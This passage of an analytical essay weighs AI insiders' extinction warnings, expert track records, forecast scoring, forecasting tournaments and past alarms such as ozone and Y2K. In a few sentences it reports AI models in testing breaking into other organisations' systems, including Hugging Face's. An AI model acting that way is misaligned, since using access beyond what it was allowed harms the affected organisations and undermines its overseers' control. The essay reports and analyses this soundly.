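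The best evidence of sincerity is what a speaker gave up. Coxon told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but his warning gave him no obvious way to profit from them, since he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness and stricter rules could lower their value. He did gain fame, which could help a great deal if he wants to influence policy. Even so, if he had been trying to get rich from AI, he would probably have stayed until his first shares vested.

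A promise to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence of conviction than the sacrifice itself. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected his and other researchers' posts, asks whether he and his colleagues will do so when Anthropic sells shares to the public. He may be sincere, but nobody can accept his offer, so he gives up nothing by making it.

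Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon. But he admitted that his employer, which presents itself as the most careful of the leading AI companies, had no plan for its central safety problem. He would have had little reason to include that if his warning were advertising. The warnings also created a risk for both companies as they were preparing to sell shares. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that within a day Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

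Company leaders have more to gain from warnings than their researchers do. They may attract investors by making their products seem powerful, and they may benefit from rules that hold back smaller rivals. Scott Alexander answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that many of them gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He helped to found OpenAI ten months later, so he can't have been advertising its products.

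Altman's views on regulation are harder to interpret. In 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, which fits the theory that large companies want to shut out competitors. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. That fits the theory less well, although he may have adapted to an administration that disliked regulation.

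Marcus argues that the warnings have enriched AI companies, whatever the speakers intended, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time they hear one. Investment did grow as the warnings spread, but AI products were also improving and selling well, so the warnings may not have caused the growth. Even if they did, that has no bearing on whether they are true. His argument does give people who fear AI a reason to think harder about the effects of speaking out.

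### What insiders know

Sincere insiders can still be unreliable, because people who fear AI may choose to work on it. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is genuine but says he belonged to a movement worried about AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, readers who thought his work had first alarmed him were wrong. Outsiders learn little about what happened inside a company when someone who was worried before joining is still worried on leaving.

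Alexander's evidence about company leaders has the same weakness. If Altman believed in the danger before he had a company, he didn't invent it to sell a product, but he didn't learn of it from secret research either. Showing that a belief is old helps rebut the charge of marketing, but it also limits how much the belief can owe to inside knowledge.

Marks observed that senior staff are more worried. This may be because they know more about the most advanced systems, or because they joined when the company was small and attracted mainly people who already feared AI. An outsider could test these explanations by looking at people who joined without strong views. If most of them became more worried as they learned more, that would be good evidence of danger, because it couldn't be explained by who had applied for the job.

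For the same reason, a change of mind is usually more informative than a repeated opinion. Christiano had worried about AI for years, so the new information in September was his view that recent progress had brought a serious danger close. He would have been less likely to say this if progress had been slow or harmless.

Insiders also influence one another. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Ian Duncan, claims that people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to the same core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. It describes nearly 500 people gathering in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025 for a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction, many of them employees of organisations that build AI or try to restrain it. The essay is hostile, and much of it concerns the community's private lives, which are irrelevant to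 whether AI is dangerous. But the social ties matter when judging how many insiders' warnings are independent.

Alexander replies that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey, mostly of academics, in which over half gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The survey makes it less likely that company culture alone produced the fear, but it doesn't show that the academics reached their views independently, since they could have read the same books and essays as the insiders.

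Insiders do have earlier access. One of the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July was still in internal testing, so staff knew what it could do before anyone outside. Insiders can also see whether managers skip safety checks. Coxon's testimony on this was milder than his posts suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected pressure to do so in future.

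This private knowledge is mostly about present systems, which Hubinger himself considers low-risk. His 10% depends on how much more capable systems will behave, how soon they will arrive and whether anyone will learn to control them. Having seen today's models helps with those questions but doesn't settle them, so he has to rely on many of the same public arguments as everyone else. Shendruk complains that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), the public has to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to examine.

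An outsider can partly avoid this problem by examining the evidence that insiders cite. Coxon said the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, helped persuade him to speak. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures. On this view, better isolation and monitoring would deal with the immediate risk, though he accepted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. In July Anthropic described its models' break-ins at other organisations mainly as failures of its test procedures, but in September it also blamed the models' reckless reasoning.

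*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), written with the student Nobel Suhendra, offers a third interpretation of the same events. It argues that language models continue a plan from within and can't step back to check whether it has become absurd, so their worst behaviour shows the limits of their intelligence rather than a will of their own. If that is right, a machine rebellion is less likely than Coxon fears, but a system that can't check whether its plan is absurd could still do enormous damage if it had access to enough of the world's computers.

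### Enthusiasts, officials and critics

Reassurances deserve the same scrutiny as warnings. Michael leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, and he helped negotiate with Anthropic before the two sides went to court over the company's limits on military use. Suppose an official in his position had a 95% chance of rejecting the warning if there were no danger and a 90% chance if there were. His rejection should then lower a 5% credence in the danger only to about 4.7%. If he had endorsed the warning, the credence should have risen to 9.5%, because an official in his position would rarely do that.

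People who invest in AI have an even clearer interest. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who would profit from restrictions. The terms come from the American ban on alcohol, which both preachers and illegal distillers welcomed. The same division fits opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI companies that new rules could burden, while other enthusiasts have no money at stake but hope that AI will cure diseases in time to help people they love. That sincere hope could still make them too quick to dismiss a danger.

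After Coxon's resignation, many social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of taking part in a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks for their own reasons. He concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Because there is money on both sides, the amount of comment for either side is a poor guide to what informed people think.

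Critics can have a stake in the answer even if they own no shares. Marcus has argued for years that people overrate language models, and he would look foolish if these models soon became superintelligent. Yann LeCun is developing an alternative to them at AMI Labs, so he benefits if investors think the current approach is a dead end. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, wants readers to focus on the harm AI companies are already doing, and it would probably argue for that focus whether or not extinction was a real prospect. Trail of Bits sells security services, so it is likely to notice the security failures in any incident.

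Few of these critics have seen the most advanced unreleased models. That matters when they make claims about what such models can do, but much less when they point out a gap in an argument. Marcus asks how a superintelligent machine with a motive to harm people would kill all of them, and says he has never seen a good answer. He doesn't need access to a laboratory to ask this, and the question is just as hard to answer whatever his interests are.

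### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five sources of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise by people qualified to judge it, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often can't check an expert's premises but may be able to tell who answers objections. In the AI dispute, she could check whether people who warn of extinction respond to Marcus's question in detail, and whether critics explain how people would control a system far more capable than themselves. Goldman recognised that this method can mislead, because a skilled debater may seem to be winning while being wrong.

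He was cautious about agreement too. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Once a listener knows what the guru thinks, she learns nothing more from hearing that a thousand followers agree. Their agreement adds evidence only if they would have been more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. Many AI researchers learned the argument for extinction risk from a few writers, so the number who agree overstates the evidence, even though most of them don't believe whatever they are told.

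Qualifications help to exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but they don't settle this dispute, because both sides include eminent researchers. They can also be in the wrong subject. Coxon is probably clever, since he won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the medal is poor evidence that he can predict how governments would respond to a dangerous machine. Some of his opponents instead understated his experience, calling him an entry-level employee although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

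Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best guide to which experts to trust. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, though, and a record on easier questions helps only if the skill carries over to that one.

When Gowers agreed to join an AI safety institute's advisory panel, he had always worried more about climate change than about AI. But he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He took their concern as a reason to study the question himself, without adopting their estimates. A minister with less time could do something similar by paying people with no position in the dispute to examine the arguments.

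### The engineers and managers of the Space Shuttle

Experts inside one organisation can also disagree. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

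NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. The first was Challenger and the second was Columbia, in 2003. Exactly two losses in 135 flights would have a 24% chance if the true risk were the engineers' 1 in 100, but less than a one-in-a-million chance if it were the managers' 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore about 260,000 times more likely on the engineers' figure.

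The comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger, when the accident could have influenced the engineers. Counting only the flights after Challenger removes this problem. NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle to make it safer, but still lost one in the next 110 flights. That outcome is over 300 times more likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 than if it was 1 in 100,000.

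Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' optimism. They may have been trying to protect their funding by assuring the government that the Shuttle was safe, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Either would produce the same low estimate of the risk, so an outsider could have discounted it without deciding whether the managers were honest.

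This gives some support to people who trust AI insiders, because the engineers knew the shuttle best, and those with more reason to keep it flying badly underestimated the danger. But the engineers also had better evidence than anyone has about extinction. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for improvements and special care, Feynman thought a failure rate below 1 in 100 might be possible but 1 in 1,000 probably wasn't. Hubinger has no comparable record of superintelligent systems to base an estimate on.

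NASA's managers were less worried than its engineers, whereas Marks says that at AI companies the senior people are more worried. Their concern should carry extra weight if they have the usual incentive to call their product safe, but less if talk of danger helps them raise money. We can't tell from the Shuttle's history which incentive is stronger at an AI company.

### What speakers could disclose

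People who warn of catastrophe, or who reject such a warning, can make their claims easier to judge by stating the event, the deadline and any assumption about safeguards. Hubinger gave the chance of extinction within the next decade, which runs to 2036. Coxon wrote that his colleagues feared extinction by the end of the decade, in 2030. Shendruk then attached the 2030 deadline to Hubinger's figure, which made Hubinger's claim considerably more extreme. A critic who calls the risk negligible should give a figure too.

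Speakers could also say when they formed their view and what has changed it since. Coxon could say which of his reasons come from what he saw at work and which he accepted before he joined. He could show any confidential evidence to an independent reviewer who has permission to see it. The reviewer could confirm that a test took place or that a manager overruled a safety team without agreeing with him about extinction.

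Everyone should declare their interests, including shares in AI companies, grants from foundations worried about AI, investments in competitors, consulting fees and, for officials, any dispute with the company concerned. Huxiu calls for compulsory declarations, independent replication and outside oversight. Declarations would let a listener judge how likely each person was to say the same thing whether or not it was true, though they wouldn't show who is right.

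Companies could give outsiders better evidence than individual resignations by letting an independent body survey all their technical staff anonymously. The surveyors would collect employees' risk estimates before they discussed them with each other, repeat the questions every year, and publish how many people replied. The results would include employees who aren't worried, who rarely make the news. Surveying new employees in their first week would also show whether people become more or less concerned after they gain access to unreleased models.

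Insiders' silence is informative only if they are free to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. While such agreements are in force, an employee who sees a serious danger may say nothing, so a lack of warnings should not reassure outsiders much.

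## Whether forecasting skill carries over to catastrophes

Anyone who follows Goldman's advice to check experts' track records has to use their records on questions other than extinction, such as elections, epidemics or next year's AI models. Those records help if people who do well on such questions also judge catastrophes better, and if the scores would reveal when they don't.

### How forecasts are scored

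The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, used earlier to compare two forecasts of rain. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, her penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, her penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. That penalty is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

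Under both rules, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% instead, it rises to 0.25. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are 0.61 and 0.76.

For rare events, the two rules behave very differently.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
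|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so forecasts of 1% and one in a million score almost the same whether or not the event happens. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it penalizes the one-in-a-million forecast much more if the event happens.

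### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score was around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

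However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which supports pooling forecasts for questions like these, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Assuming no change is also a poor guide to extinction risk, because that forecast would have been right every year so far whatever the risk was.

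The biggest surprises were in AI. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
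|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closely related, because they all reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. If they were independent tests, the results would be about 65 times more likely on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology too, as both groups did with green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

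The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, though with only 38 questions the analysis could have missed a modest link. The results still weaken a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction to the experts' 3%. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that anyone who trusted such estimates should favour the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that they outperform experts in a field. The superforecasters did not outperform the experts on the questions answered so far in this tournament.

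### Being wrong about the pace of AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and also found that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI's performance on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September.

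AI researchers made some of the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that even that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5%.

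Todd's ranking is less rigorous than the tournament's because he chose which forecasts to compare and some of them were informal. Most forecasters were wrong about what AI could do, but he notes that they correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A catastrophe is also an effect on the world, and AI doesn't cause one just by scoring well on tests.

For the same reason, a forecaster's mistake about the pace of progress doesn't show that she is wrong about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving advanced AI a 38% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does. An expert put those chances at 60% and 5%, and so arrived at 3%. If both become certain that advanced AI is coming, their estimates rise to 1% and 5%. The expert's estimate is still five times as high because they disagree about whether people could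 control such a system, and its early arrival is little evidence about that.

The superforecaster still has to raise her estimate, which in this example takes it above the 0.4% at which restraint became worthwhile. Anyone whose low figure depends on slow progress should do the same. The experts on the institute's panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher when they assumed rapid progress. An enthusiast who expected fast progress and no disaster has also done well over the past 18 months, but so far only the prediction of fast progress has been seriously tested.

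### Overestimates that scores don't reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a long record would fail to reveal an important fault, the habit of overestimating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The two answer different sets of questions, but in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that he would score better than G.

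The numbers are so large because G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by about half a percentage point on average. Under the logarithmic score, this adds about 0.0025 to her average penalty on those questions, or 0.000025 across all of them. Depending on what happens, both forecasters' penalties vary by around 0.3 from one question to the next. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After a hundred million questions, it is about 0.00003, roughly the size of the gap between F and G.

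The Brier score squares G's small errors, so the gap is only about 0.0000003, and the effect of luck doesn't shrink to that size until about a trillion questions. In general, if G never gives a probability below ε, the gap is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of questions needed is then proportional to 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, respectively.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable", because their result depends heavily on how they set up the test. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If all those questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors would show up with even fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent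 events and none of them happens, she has almost certainly been overestimating, since that result would have a probability of only 0.7% if she were right.

A tournament that asked hundreds of questions about rare events could therefore catch people who habitually overestimate their probability. No tournament has yet done this for anything resembling extinction, and someone who estimates the risk of dam failures well may still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't tell from existing records whether a p(doom) of 1% should be one in a million.

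Scores reveal underestimates much more readily than overestimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says one in a million loses 9.2 points more than one who says 1% if the event happens, and only 0.01 points less if it doesn't. She therefore needs about 900 rare events that don't happen to make up for one that does. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

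Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure to report the high end of their range. Strictly, a forecaster's best report is her mean estimate. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she should report about 0.5%, which is fifty times her lower figure. But a minister calculating expected loss also needs the mean, so it is hard to call the higher figure inflated.

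Forecasters of extinction don't face this penalty, because nobody would be left to apply it. A forecaster who says 0% will have a perfect score for as long as anyone can check. The tournament's organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

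The method assumes that working harder brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict each other's answers than by seeking the truth. Both assumptions may not hold for AI extinction, because there is little evidence to find and everyone can now look up the 2022 medians. Someone entering a new tournament could do well by starting from 0.38% and adjusting it slightly, regardless of her own view. The forecasts might then agree more closely without being any more accurate.

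### A million forecasts on ordinary questions

The largest test of collective forecasts so far appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. A team at Tel Aviv University led by Michael Gilead analysed 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on three prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, and on the forecasting site Metaculus. *The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, reports that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

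In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) wrote of the markets' calibration, "Can't beat that." But calibration is only part of accuracy. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The prediction platforms did better than this forecaster. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that they were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and that participants became better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't as the event approached.

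The study also found consistent errors in some of the areas that matter most. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. This gives some support to the suspicion that forecasts of disaster are too high. It seems to conflict with the evidence on AI progress, but the questions may be of different kinds. Market questions are often about whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't, whereas forecasters in the tournament predicted how high a test score would go.

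Forecasters could also overestimate rare disasters tenfold and still score well overall. If events given a 1% chance really happened 0.1% of the time, the error would be less than one percentage point, which looks small next to errors on events given a 50% chance. But it would reverse a government's decision if the break-even probability were 0.4%, because the forecast is above that threshold and the true rate is below it.

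The questions in the study ran for a few years at most. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that markets misprice more distant events because traders can earn more from a savings account than by waiting years for a bet to pay. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct by 2100. Someone who thinks humanity has a 97% chance of surviving until then could pay 97 cents for a contract worth a dollar if it does, but would earn only about 3% over more than seventy years.

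Old predictions might show whether forecasting skill lasts over decades, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable.

### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that a model had reached parity with superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The test keeps adding new questions because a model trained after an event may have the answer in its training data.

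Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did about 12 points worse than the professionals, so including weaker forecasters made the AI team less accurate.

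The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which regularly asks four leading models for probabilities of catastrophic risks and publishes the median. At its launch in September, the models gave a higher probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity than the institute's expert panel had given on a similar question a few months earlier.

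| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median of four AI models | Median of expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Models can answer hundreds of questions about different dates and levels of harm without getting tired, and can revise every answer when the news changes. They also have a better record on ordinary questions than most people who give a p(doom).

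However, that record is open to the same doubt as a superforecaster's, because ForecastBench can't test whether a model is right about the end of civilisation. Models learned much of what they know about AI risk from people arguing about it, so their agreement with experts is weak evidence that the experts are right. The first four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may share faults. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The published figure can also change when a newer model replaces an old one, even if nothing has happened in the world.

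AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, which could make their risk estimates too low. Assuming that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the high end of their forecast range raised the models' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The 0.47% estimate is only just above the 0.4% break-even probability from the earlier example, so if it were a fifth too high, the choice would change from restraint to proceeding.

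### What could settle the matter

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight, and whether those people hold different views about extinction. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by less than 10%.

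Such results will again be mostly about the pace of AI. In the 2023 project, even the answer to one of the best questions about danger would have narrowed the gap between the two sides by only about 5%.

Smaller disasters could provide more direct evidence. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters both thought AI would probably cause a serious accident by 2050, so a single accident wouldn't show which group is right about extinction. Later events would be more informative. The superforecasters would have reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk if each major AI accident did more damage than the last despite new safeguards, and the experts would have reason to lower theirs if people contained the accidents quickly.

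A conditional forecast states how a risk would change if something observable happened, which makes part of the prediction testable sooner. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Testers can find out whether a model has these abilities long before anyone knows whether there will be an epidemic. The risk itself is much harder to check. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two.

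A minister also needs to know what her policy would cause, which a conditional forecast may not show. For example, if governments restricted AI only after a terrifying accident, catastrophe could be more likely in futures with restrictions than in those without, even if the restrictions reduced the danger. According to Alexander, the institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can't replay the real world, but they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare an AI model's forecast of the effect with what actually follows. This could at least show how much accuracy models lose when they move from predicting events to predicting the effects of a choice.

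## How past warnings of catastrophe turned out

Forecasting tournaments have run for only a few years, but scientists, officials and campaigners have warned of disaster for much longer, and we now know whether many of their warnings came true. Researchers who count the results reach opposite conclusions, largely because they start from different lists of warnings.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings* in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first covered missed warnings, such as those about asbestos. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

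Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which collected 88 cases that critics had called overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

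| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, acid rain, radon in homes |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

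Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, so the review shows that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones, but it can't show how often warnings in general are true. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because proving something harmless takes much more than failing to find harm. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning should also count false alarms that no government acted on. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms compared with 28 real risks.

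Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a count that started from a better sample. Allan Mazur, a social scientist at Syracuse University, took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Lawless couldn't have chosen them by how they turned out, since many were still unsettled when he wrote, but he included only warnings that had already caused a public argument.

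Other counts are much less favourable. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, gathered 71 possible parallels to the alarm over climate change and kept the 26 that involved forecasts of human catastrophe, had support from experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. He judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and that government action did harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked the two cases he knew well. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green's study coded the effect of radon as the opposite of the forecast, which would mean that radon in homes saves lives. Most experts believe it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner list the same warning as a real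 risk.

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) looked only at forecasts of climate catastrophe. They found 79 made since 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release from their university. By the end of 2020, 48 of these forecasts had passed their deadlines, and all 48 were wrong. The average deadline was about two decades away, both for forecasts made before 2000 and for later ones.

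### Ozone, famine, computers and flu

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight would split them and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Their evidence was laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. CFC manufacturers called the theory unproven, and official estimates of the eventual loss fluctuated. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16% in 1979 and at 2–4% in 1984. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but many other countries did little.

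In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first halved CFC production and later phased it out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without these controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

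The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, and India had needed huge grain imports after two failed monsoons. But agronomists such as Norman Borlaug were already introducing more productive wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, but not hundreds of millions, and food production has since grown faster than population. The economist Julian Simon later argued that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes.

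Fear of overpopulation also did harm. Ehrlich favoured ending food aid to countries he considered beyond help. In a single year in the mid-1970s, India's government sterilised more than six million men, many of them under pressure.

The year 2000 problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about this by the early 1970s, and an article by the consultant Peter de Jager drew wide attention to it in 1993. Anyone could check the fault by reading the code or setting a computer's clock forward, so the disagreement was about its consequences. The economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a severe recession at 70%, while sceptics suspected consultants of exaggerating the danger to win business.

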